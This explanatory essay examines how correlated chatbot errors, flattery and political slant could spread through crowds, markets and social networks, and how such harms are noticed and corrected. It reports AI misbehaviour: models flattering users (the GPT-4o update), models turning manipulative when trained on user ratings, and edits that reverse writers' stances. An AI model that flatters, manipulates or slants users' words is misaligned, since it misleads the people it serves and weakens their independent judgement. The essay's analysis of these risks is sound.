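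Two good forecasters should often agree, so similar predictions are not necessarily a fault. The models also seem to have worked from the same prepared research, which would make their predictions more alike. The researchers, who work for a forecasting company, gave no margins of error and chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, so their ranking is more reliable than the exact point differences.

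Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined forecasts from 15 models on 94 questions that had resolved after the models' training ended. A plain average had a mean squared error of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A statistical method that weighted the models based on older questions reached 0.241. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and individual accuracy hardly affected the weights. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so the combined forecast fell when they gave higher probabilities.

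The models therefore err in different ways, but using those differences required a record of past mistakes, and the result was still barely better than a coin toss. An ordinary user who asks two popular chatbots has no such record and will usually take their agreement as confirmation.

### Have the models' errors reached people?

If people absorb the models' errors, human crowds will become less diverse too. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did move towards what the models would later predict, but both could simply have been moving towards the truth. Spiro separated the two influences with

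change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − old forecast)

The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, meaning that the crowd moved 2.3% of the way toward the models' forecasts, beyond the movement explained by the truth. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the study detected no transfer. But it had only 23% power, so it would have missed a real effect the size of the estimate about three times in four. Metaculus forecasters are also a poor stand-in for the public, because their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any model's, so they had little reason to copy one.

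Spiro also compared people's and models' average errors across five topics, such as technology and health. Before ChatGPT the two patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that models learned mistakes that people already made. The similarity disappeared afterwards, but with only five topics the change could easily be due to chance. Because people and models are judged against the same outcomes, a run of surprises in one topic would also make both look biased in the same way. If models did inherit common human errors, a chatbot would be more likely to confirm an old mistake that a colleague might have challenged than to introduce a new one.

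### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on questions with three wrong options, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on questions with more options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

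Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. This fits the hypothesis in *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) that systems built from shared components produce similar outcomes for the same people. But more accurate models also shared more of their remaining errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, their errors could therefore become both rarer and more uniform. This may not happen in every field. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research on tasks where many equally accurate models reach conflicting decisions about the same person.

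Comparing with random picking underestimates how often people make the same error independently. Most people who don't know the capital of Australia say Sydney. If 80% of those who get it wrong choose Sydney and 10% choose each of two other cities, two of them who have never met will give the same wrong answer 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed models from the same two leaderboards and allowed each answer option to have its own difficulty. Their model is

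P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

where θ is a language model's ability, d is how easy the option is to judge, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. After this adjustment, most of the unexplained agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

The adjustment can also hide a real problem. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the models no longer appeared correlated, because questions that all of them got wrong looked like hard questions. The correlation reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models. If every current model shares a blind spot, comparing them with one another can't reveal it. In the larger and more varied of the two leaderboards, Jo and colleagues concluded that some of the similarity was real, because models clustered by developer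 and not by subject.

To tell whether AI has made things worse, we need to know why advisers agree on wrong answers, which requires giving people the same questions as the models. But shared errors don't cancel out, whatever their cause. If every adviser says Australia's capital is Sydney because that is a tempting mistake, the majority is still wrong.

### Sameness in writing

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) makes a similar claim about open-ended writing, where there is no correct answer. Its researchers asked 25 models to "Write a metaphor involving time", 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 answers, followed by many rarer images. In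 answers from 43 models that the original team supplied, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers were therefore closer to forming one cluster than two, but time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues mainly criticise the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* scored the similarity of two answers with an automated measure, treated scores above 0.8 as convergence, and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. But answers to the same prompt share a topic, so two poems about time will resemble each other more than a poem and a recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs already scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* did so two to three times as often, so this baseline doesn't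 explain all of the similarity. Changing the prompt also made the answers more varied, which gives users some control.

Neither study asked people to answer the same prompts. Kim and colleagues report that Wenger and Kenett did, and found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. Jo and colleagues cite Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that generative AI made individuals more creative but made their collective output less diverse. The crowd that consulted a chatbot showed the same trade-off.

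It is less clear that chatbots make people's opinions more alike. Ghosh and colleagues argue that uniform answers make users' beliefs more uniform, but their review contains no measurements of its own. Hewitt and colleagues found that the overall spread of opinion did not narrow after people discussed policies with a chatbot. A single model can also give different answers to different groups. Ghosh and colleagues describe research in which Google's Bard refused questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. Errors may therefore be more uniform among speakers of one language than across the world.

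### Better for each firm, worse for both

Similar decisions might cause harm, even though similar metaphors don't. Researchers call this pattern algorithmic monoculture. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), the philosopher Kathleen Creel defines it as one algorithm dominating a sector or, more typically, several algorithms making similar decisions because people built them in similar ways from similar data.

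Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published the standard model of algorithmic monoculture in 2021. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) describes how firms in the model take turns, in random order, to hire one candidate each. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that all the firms share, then hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

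An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Two firms are looking for one outstanding candidate among many ordinary ones. The algorithm ranks her first 50% of the time and second 12% of the time. Each firm's own evaluator ranks her first 40% of the time, and the evaluators make independent mistakes. A firm's chance of hiring her depends on what both firms use:

| This firm uses | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its own evaluator |
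|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 31% | 40% |
| Its own evaluator | 30% | 32% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both choose it, each has a 31% chance, compared with 32% if both had kept their own evaluators. If the algorithm overlooks the candidate, the second firm repeats the mistake, whereas an independent evaluator might have noticed her.

The loss in this example is small. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, however many firms there are, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the best achievable, provided the advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The guarantee weakens gradually as the advice becomes more biased, and disappears if the bias can be arbitrarily large. A slight bias would therefore do limited damage in this kind of market.

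Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with real CVs and 20 firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When every firm picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. But all the firms were filling the same job, so 20 flawless screeners would have rejected the same 75%. The simulation measures how much the models agree, and an applicant who got no interviews may have been unsuitable.

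### A hundred banks in one crisis

The harm from hiring errors mostly adds up one error at a time. The danger is greater where harm occurs only when many institutions make the same mistake at once. Suppose a rumour spreads overnight that a sound bank is failing. By morning, 100 other banks must decide whether to keep lending to it, and it will collapse if 20 or more stop. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly believing the rumour.

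If the banks decide independently, five make the mistake on average, and the chance that 20 or more do is about one in 10 million. If all 100 follow the same chatbot, which also has a 5% chance of being wrong, the average is still five, but either all of them make the mistake or none do. The sound bank then collapses in 5% of such crises.

| How the 100 banks decide | Average number wrong | Chance that 20 or more are wrong |
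|---|---|---|
| Independently, 5% error rate | 5 | About 1 in 10 million |
| Independently, 10% error rate | 10 | 0.2% |
| All follow one chatbot, 5% error rate | 5 | 5% |
| A third follow each of three chatbots with independent 5% error rates | 5 | 14% |

The second row is the hardest case for a regulator. Bankers who are wrong 10% of the time make twice as many mistakes as the chatbot, so a supervisor who checked each bank's record would recommend the chatbot to all of them. Yet these bankers cause a collapse in only one in 500 such crises.

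Competition between vendors could make things worse. With three chatbots, any of the three could be wrong, and a third of the banks is enough to cause the collapse. If the collapse took 50 banks, at least two chatbots would have to fail together, and the chance of that would be only 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single chatbot. Variety among vendors therefore helps when the system can survive the failure of any one of them.

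The example exaggerates in two ways. Real bankers are not independent even without chatbots, since they read the same news and use similar risk models, and financial herding existed before chatbots did. They also wouldn't all get the same answer, because they would word the question differently, add their own information and ask their colleagues. But in this example, 20 banks following the chatbot would be enough to cause a collapse.

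Any shared mistake could cause such an event, including an honest factual error, so the argument is not mainly about quirks. Flattery might keep decisions varied when users disagree, because a flattering chatbot would tell a calm banker to stay calm and a frightened one to get out. In a panic, though, most people lean the same way, so the chatbot would support the same mistake in nearly every office. A political slant could also be a shared error in a government's decisions, for example if many officials asked a chatbot whether to impose a curfew.

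### Do decision-makers rely on chatbots like this?

Institutions share algorithms in at least one field, hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, uses data on 4 million job applications from 3 million people, all screened by algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. Of the applications that Black applicants submitted, 25.87% went to positions that had an adverse impact on Black applicants by American employment standards. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%. One supplier's faults can therefore affect many people through employers that appear to decide separately.

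This evidence applies only partly to chatbots. Employers buy screening software for a fixed purpose and run every applicant through it, whereas an official may ask a chatbot once, privately, and ignore the answer. Spiro states that people widely use language models for analysis and decision support in finance and policy, but one of the works cited in support is about whether ChatGPT can predict share prices, not how many bankers depend on it. Neither Spiro's forecasting data nor the hiring data measures how often officials, bankers or doctors consult a chatbot before a decision, or how often they follow its answer.

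A crisis exercise could measure this directly. Organisers could give 100 officials the same simulated bank run or disease outbreak, let a random half use their usual chatbots, and compare how many mistakes each half makes and how often officials within each half make the same one. They would need many different scenarios, because a chatbot that is wrong in one crisis out of 20 would look excellent in most of them.

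## Looking for feedback that enlarges or entrenches the effect

A shared mistake in a crisis can do all its damage in a day, but small effects that build up gradually may not add up to a catastrophe, because they fade. In the earlier example, conversations that added 0.1 points a week to a mistaken belief could never push it past 1 point if 10% of the total faded every week. The total could go much higher only with a feedback loop, in which an effect of the behaviour strengthens the behaviour or its later effects.

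Suppose that each week a loop adds back a fraction *g* of whatever has already built up. If the conversations add *e* and a fraction *d* fades, the total levels off at

e / (d − g)

as long as *g* is smaller than *d*. With the same numbers as before, a loop that adds back 5% a week doubles the ceiling to 2 points, and one that adds back 9% raises it to 10. At 10% or more there is no ceiling. A loop could also entrench an effect without enlarging it, for example by making people dismiss evidence against what they already believe, so that *d* shrinks towards zero. Anyone who argues that chatbot quirks lead gradually to catastrophe has to name a loop strong enough to do one of these things. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes loops of its own, but they run through jobs and political power and would work without any quirk.

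### Edits that lean one way

Chatbots also rewrite what people say to each other. A LinkedIn feature for improving posts did this for more than two years. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether such edits shift the opinion a writer expressed. They gave nine models from five families arguments and tweets that people had written on 13 contested topics, such as gun control, nuclear energy and feminism. The models had to turn each argument into a post, or improve each tweet, while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Five automated classifiers then scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Together, they correctly identified whether the writer was for or against in 87% to 90% of the human texts. The bias of an edit is the edited text's score minus the original's.

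Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, pushed the tweets it improved towards "in favour" on five topics out of six and towards "against" on atheism. The other families had largely similar biases. These averages exclude edits that reversed a tweet's stance, because few users would publish a post that contradicted their own view, but such reversals were common. Gemma turned 61% of the tweets against feminism into posts that scored as favourable, and only 0.4% of the favourable ones into posts against. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the one proprietary model, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. In one tweet, someone asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 as president, and a Qwen model turned it into a tribute to her resilience and wisdom.

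Some of this is probably a habit of writing cheerfully, because Gemma's edits favoured both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Other results look more like a political slant. When Gemma drafted posts from arguments, nearly all the reversals on gun control were in favour of it, and nearly all those on the death penalty were against it. The classifiers may also be scoring tone rather than opinion. They scored a tweet by someone scared of ending up as a vicar as opposing atheism, and as opposing it more strongly after a model had tidied it up. The researchers suggest adding human participants in future work, which would help show how much of the bias readers notice.

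A model's stated opinions poorly predict how it edits posts. The correlation between the two was only 0.41, and on atheism the models expressed favourable opinions but edited posts to be less favourable to it.

### How a small push could grow ninefold

An AI-edited post can start a feedback loop. Other users read it, shift their opinions slightly, and write their next posts from their new positions, and the AI then pushes those posts in the same direction again. To estimate the result, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of opinion that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990. In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinion they first held and the opinions their contacts appear to hold. In the adapted version, the AI alters how users' opinions appear to one another.

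The mechanism is easiest to see if all users are identical. Suppose that everyone starts at opinion x₀, gives weight *w* to that first opinion and the rest to other people's posts, and has an AI that adds a constant bias *b* to every post. Then

next opinion = w × x₀ + (1 − w) × (current opinion + b)

Opinions stop moving when the next opinion equals the current one. Calling that final opinion *x* gives

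x = w × x₀ + (1 − w)(x + b)

w × x = w × x₀ + (1 − w) × b

x − x₀ = b(1 − w)/w

If *w* is 0.5, the lasting shift in opinion equals *b*, the amount by which the AI changes a single post. If *w* is 0.1, the shift is 9*b*, because the first round adds 0.9*b*, the second adds 0.81*b*, and each later round adds 90% as much as the one before.

A constant push can't continue for ever on a scale that ends at 1. In the version that Tsirtsis and colleagues analyse, the AI instead pulls every post towards a point that it treats as neutral, and the pull weakens as people get closer. If an edited post keeps a fraction *m* of its distance from that point, and everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, the AI's initial bias is multiplied by

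(1 − w) / [w + (1 − w)(1 − m)]

When *m* is 1, this is the simple formula. When *m* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.1, the multiplier is 3.2 instead of 9.

The researchers also simulated the process on maps of real social networks, including one with about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million connections. They estimated the AI's effect on each post from Gemma's edits, had a fraction of users run all their posts through the AI, and let opinions evolve for 100 rounds. In one simulation, most users began against abortion. The average opinion stayed against it without AI, but became more favourable as more users adopted the AI. With 60% of users adopting it, the largest lasting shift across many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinion was 8.9 times the average bias that the AI added to people's first opinions. The shift was largest when the two camps were nearly equal and the AI favoured the smaller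 one.

The networks and the edits were real, but the researchers chose how stubborn the users were and what they believed at the start. The changes in opinion were simulated, and the simulation didn't include users reading the news. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that connecting the model with real effects would require a large study on a real platform.

In this model, the loop enlarges a bias without entrenching it, because opinions recover once the cause is removed. If the platform switches the AI off after opinions have shifted by 9*b*, the shift shrinks by a fraction *w* every round, since everyone still gives weight to their first opinion. With *w* at 0.1, about half of the shift is gone after seven rounds.

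### How much weight people give their first opinion

The result here depends on *w*, and the best available evidence for its value comes from experiments on advice. In these, a participant estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate and may then revise their own. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the adviser's estimate when the adviser seemed poor, 37% when the adviser was described neutrally and 48% when the adviser seemed good. If the remainder is the weight on their first opinion, the simple formula gives the following results.

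| Source of the value | w | Lasting shift |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues, poor adviser | 0.68 | 0.47b |
| Bailey and colleagues, neutral adviser | 0.63 | 0.59b |
| Bailey and colleagues, good adviser | 0.52 | 0.92b |
| A common setting in the simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues | 0.3 | 2.3b |
| Value needed for a ninefold shift | 0.1 | 9b |

With the measured values, the network shrinks the bias instead of amplifying it. Other experiments also found that people were reluctant to change their judgments. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that people typically move 30% of the way towards advice, and in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, people kept their original answer in almost 60% of cases. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that people gave their own judgment too much weight relative to advice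 from every type of adviser tested.

But these experiments mostly measure a single exchange, whereas *w* in the model is the pull that a first opinion still has after dozens of exchanges. If everyone moved 37% of the way towards other people's posts in each round and then treated the result as their original opinion, opinion would drift by 0.37*b* every round and never stop, as the formula predicts when *w* is zero. Yet in the first round these people would look exactly like people with a *w* of 0.63, so an experiment with only one exchange can't distinguish the two groups.

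There is some evidence that people's first opinions keep influencing them. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) reports that experiments have confirmed the Friedkin–Johnsen model in small and medium-sized groups. That is evidence against endless drift, but a group discussion is a weak guide to how opinions change over years on a social network. A factor of nine is therefore possible but looks like an extreme case, and a factor near one fits the experiments better.

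### One line in Grok's instructions

An AI can also change how people read a post without editing it. Users of the social network X can press "Explain this post" to get a few short points of context from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this feature with 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. They gave Grok the instructions X has published and asked it five times for three points about each post. GPT-5.4 then classified the resulting 1,170 claims.

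For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. In a statistical model that accounted for the repeated measurements, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38).

The instructions contain four guidelines for a good answer, and the researchers removed each in turn. One is that Grok should provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional). Including this line raised the gap by about 20 points, and without it the gap was no longer statistically significant.

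The audit covered one topic, used posts from 2016 and did not test whether the explanations changed anybody's mind. An individual claim could also be true even if its selection was slanted. But the result shows how easily a platform could bias communication between its users, on purpose or by accident, since a single sentence was enough to introduce the bias without changing the model.

### Ratings that reward the quirk

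Training could create another loop, in which users rate flattery highly, the developer trains on those ratings, and the next model flatters more. Researchers have observed parts of this loop separately. In experiments, people rated flattering answers more highly, and Claude's users gave a thumbs up unusually often to conversations that might distort their beliefs. When Williams and colleagues trained a model on ratings from simulated users, it became manipulative within a few rounds.

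The loop would keep growing only if users also wanted more flattery the more they received. But participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* enjoyed the extra-flattering chatbot less than the ordinary one, and the models tested had not become significantly more sycophantic since 2024.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented loop of this kind in a commercial model, in which the company's models began to often use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, offered at the time, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

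The cause was a reward OpenAI designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the training datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's own answers then became examples for further training, which reinforced the habit.

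OpenAI infers parts of this chain from the pattern of the data. A reward meant for a small group of users changed the model's behaviour towards everyone, and the model has hundreds of millions of users. Mentions of goblins are harmless, but people worry about the same kind of loop with flattery or slant. The goblins were unusually easy to trace because anyone can search for a word, whereas an engineer can't search a training set for a habit such as leaving out one side's best argument.

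### AI text that returns as training data

The same thing could happen across the whole internet. People publish text that a chatbot wrote or influenced, developers collect it, and the next model learns the last one's lean. Suppose that a share *s* of the training data carries the previous model's lean, that the rest is neutral, and that every new model adds a fresh lean of *b*. After many generations, the lean settles at

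b / (1 − s)

If *s* is 20%, the final lean is 1.25*b*, which is hardly worth worrying about. If *s* is 90%, it is 10*b*. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a review of such problems, describes a more general proof that a repeatedly retrained model eventually stops changing if the share of data from earlier models is small enough, though it may stop at a biased point.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine what this could do to a society's beliefs. Each person starts with one independent clue about some fact, and the best possible belief is the average of all the clues. People then repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to. They also take into account the output of an AI, which trains on everyone's current beliefs and reports a weighted average.

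Members of a large, close-knit group mostly hear one another, so their clues already count for too much, and an AI that learns from current beliefs can spread this distortion to everyone else. A developer can choose training weights that improve people's beliefs across a range of plausible societies, but only if the AI updates slowly enough. When it updates too quickly, no choice of weights does this reliably, because the AI is learning from beliefs it has just shaped.

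Giving extra weight to the minority's beliefs can help when the groups are moderately separate, but when they are very separate, the feedback amplifies the minority's errors. Using several AI systems, each specialised in one topic or community, improved learning in every case the researchers considered. Replacing them with a single global system made beliefs worse on at least one topic.

These results are theorems and are not based on measurements. In the model, the AI's only input is what people currently believe, while a real chatbot is also trained on textbooks, court records and centuries of writing that no chatbot influenced. That older material keeps *s* down, though it helps less with very recent questions.

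### Could a whole population lock in a false belief?

A feedback loop can also run through the users. Someone whose views have shifted asks different questions and shows different preferences, and the model adapts to those. Researchers have seen something like this within single conversations, in the chat logs of people in delusional spirals. Qiu, He and colleagues propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that it also happens to whole populations. They predict that people and AI will keep reinforcing each other's beliefs until nearly everyone agrees on something false, and that evidence will then hardly change their minds.

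Their explanation is that people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that a local bridge is 100 metres long. The chatbot learns from him and other users, and later tells him the bridge is about that long. He treats this as a second opinion and grows more confident, and the chatbot then learns from his greater confidence.

In their mathematical model, *n* people repeatedly measure some quantity, with random errors, and consult one AI. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. One trip round the loop multiplies confidence by

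n × λ₁ × λ₂

If this value is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is more than 1, confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain too early and later evidence can't change its mind. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 on both sides are enough for this to happen. This loop can therefore entrench an error, unlike the network of edited posts.

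The theorem is less alarming than it sounds. It counts any belief other than the exact truth as "false", and it does not establish how large the error will be. If a hundred people lock in a length of 101 metres for a 100-metre bridge, the error does little harm. The result also depends on how the AI weights its users. If it gave each of a million users a fixed weight, weights just above 0.001 on both sides would cause lock-in. But if the AI gives all its users together a total weight *T*, however many there are, the condition becomes T × λ₂ > 1, and adding users makes no difference. Qiu and colleagues concede that people trust each member of a group less as the group grows.

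They also simulated the process in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions on one of four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the people then revised their views. On all four questions, opinions converged on a narrow band near one extreme. On whether people will remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier, the average moved from about 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

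But the simulated people had no source except the authority, and they believed it had expertise. One small model also played every part, so the agreement may reflect that model's tendencies. Real people would have different experiences and sometimes hear from others. The researchers want future simulations to include new evidence, since a belief is locked in only if evidence fails to change it.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people held over a year on a site offering access to ChatGPT's models. They arranged the concepts in these conversations into a tree, and counted users' messages as diverse if two concepts picked at random from them tended to lie on distant branches. They were most interested in concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

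If the hypothesis is right, the diversity of users' messages should fall over time. It fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The trend should also turn downwards whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. On the main measure, it did so at all three replacements the researchers could study, although some other measures gave mixed results for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

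The researchers call this evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at certain tasks and so attract more questions about them. Even a clear fall in diversity would show only that people were writing about a narrower range of ideas, not that they shared a false belief and could not be talked out of it.

### What works against the loops

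All these models leave out or simplify things that would weaken the loop. The most important is outside information. Return to the users whose posts an AI edits, and suppose that in every round they also give weight *k* to a source that the AI doesn't influence, such as their own experience or a newspaper. The lasting shift becomes

b(1 − w − k) / (w + k)

With *w* at 0.1, a *k* of 0.2 cuts the shift from 9*b* to 2.3*b*. Qiu and colleagues mention two forces that act in the same direction in their lock-in model: fact-checking and abilities that an AI model acquires independently of people. But the source has to stay independent. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that newsrooms, universities and policymakers now use language models, and a newspaper that drafts its articles with the same model partly repeats the bias.

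Rival models reduce the overall effect if they lean in different directions. If half of all posts were pushed by +*b* and half by −*b*, the average push would be zero. With a 70–30 split it would be 0.4*b*, and even ninefold amplification would raise it to only 3.6*b*. The evidence on whether rivals differ is mixed. The five model families edited posts with similar biases, possibly because they had learned from much of the same internet text. But Grok's explanations favoured the pro-life side, while Gemma's edits favoured abortion. Competition also does not reduce flattery if every company's model pushes users towards what they already think.

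Developers replace models every few months, which limits how long any one quirk can affect opinions. How much this helps depends on how quickly opinions respond. With *w* at 0.1, opinions move about half of the full shift within seven rounds and 90% within 22. If a round of reading and posting takes a day, a quirk that lasts a month causes most of the shift. If a round takes a month, replacing the model after six months prevents more than half of it.

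Replacing a model removes a quirk only if the successor doesn't inherit it, and GPT-5.5 inherited the habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Its training examples mentioned goblins and gremlins often, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI has since removed the reward, filtered the training data and told GPT-5.5 in its coding tool to avoid mentioning the creatures.

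A successor can also acquire the same quirk independently if its developer uses similar data and rewards. This may be why flattery, which researchers measured in the assistants of 2023, is still common in the leading models of 2026. So far it seems to persist across generations without growing. A developer can reduce a quirk it measures, as OpenAI reported doing with political bias in its GPT-5 models.

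## Judging whether the harm would be noticed and corrected

Correctability means how likely people are to notice a harm, trace it to the model and reverse it before it becomes lasting. At least part of the harm can remain if nobody sees it, if nobody can tell that the model caused it, if the company has no reason to fix it, or if nobody can undo the effects on people who have already used the model.

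In 2025, OpenAI and xAI had to withdraw changes to their chatbots after public complaints. These cases are the best evidence of how correction works in practice.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

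Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as maths, coding and chat, as well as safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. It also ran a trial with a small number of real users and had experienced staff talk to the model. The automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the new version. No release test measured sycophancy. Some of the staff said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the trial results.

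Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draw on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the trial users were also more likely to come back each day, but that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate people and keep them talking. It was possible to test for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

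OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

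OpenAI withdrew the obviously flattering update within days, but the late-March version it restored was also sycophantic. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March one. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. The milder flattery therefore lasted for months, as GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional thinking more.

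OpenAI also had an earlier warning in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person had. But the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. As with other collections of such cases, this does not show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

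### Users who wanted the old model back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived, but restored it within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) says some users wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company then gave its newer models more personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the models are.

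Commercial pressure also worked against correction. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that removing a quirk can hurt a company's business. It doesn't show that OpenAI made its models more sycophantic to reach the goal, since a chatbot can be warm without endorsing everything a user says.

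OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That would be 800,000 people if the percentage refers to 800 million users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that some of them protested, partly because they found the new model cold. Software developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products.

OpenAI easily traced the April flattery because it appeared on the day of a release. It also had a strong reason to fix the problem, because its most vocal users were making fun of its product. But the fix would not by itself reverse decisions people had already made on the flattering advice, such as quitting a job or no longer speaking to a relative. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts mentions contacting those people.

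### Grok's public failures and its quieter slant

Grok replies to users publicly on X, so other people can see when it goes wrong. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation. Grok then began answering unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog, by talking about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. A reporter documented the behaviour the same day. xAI had reversed the change by the following night, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

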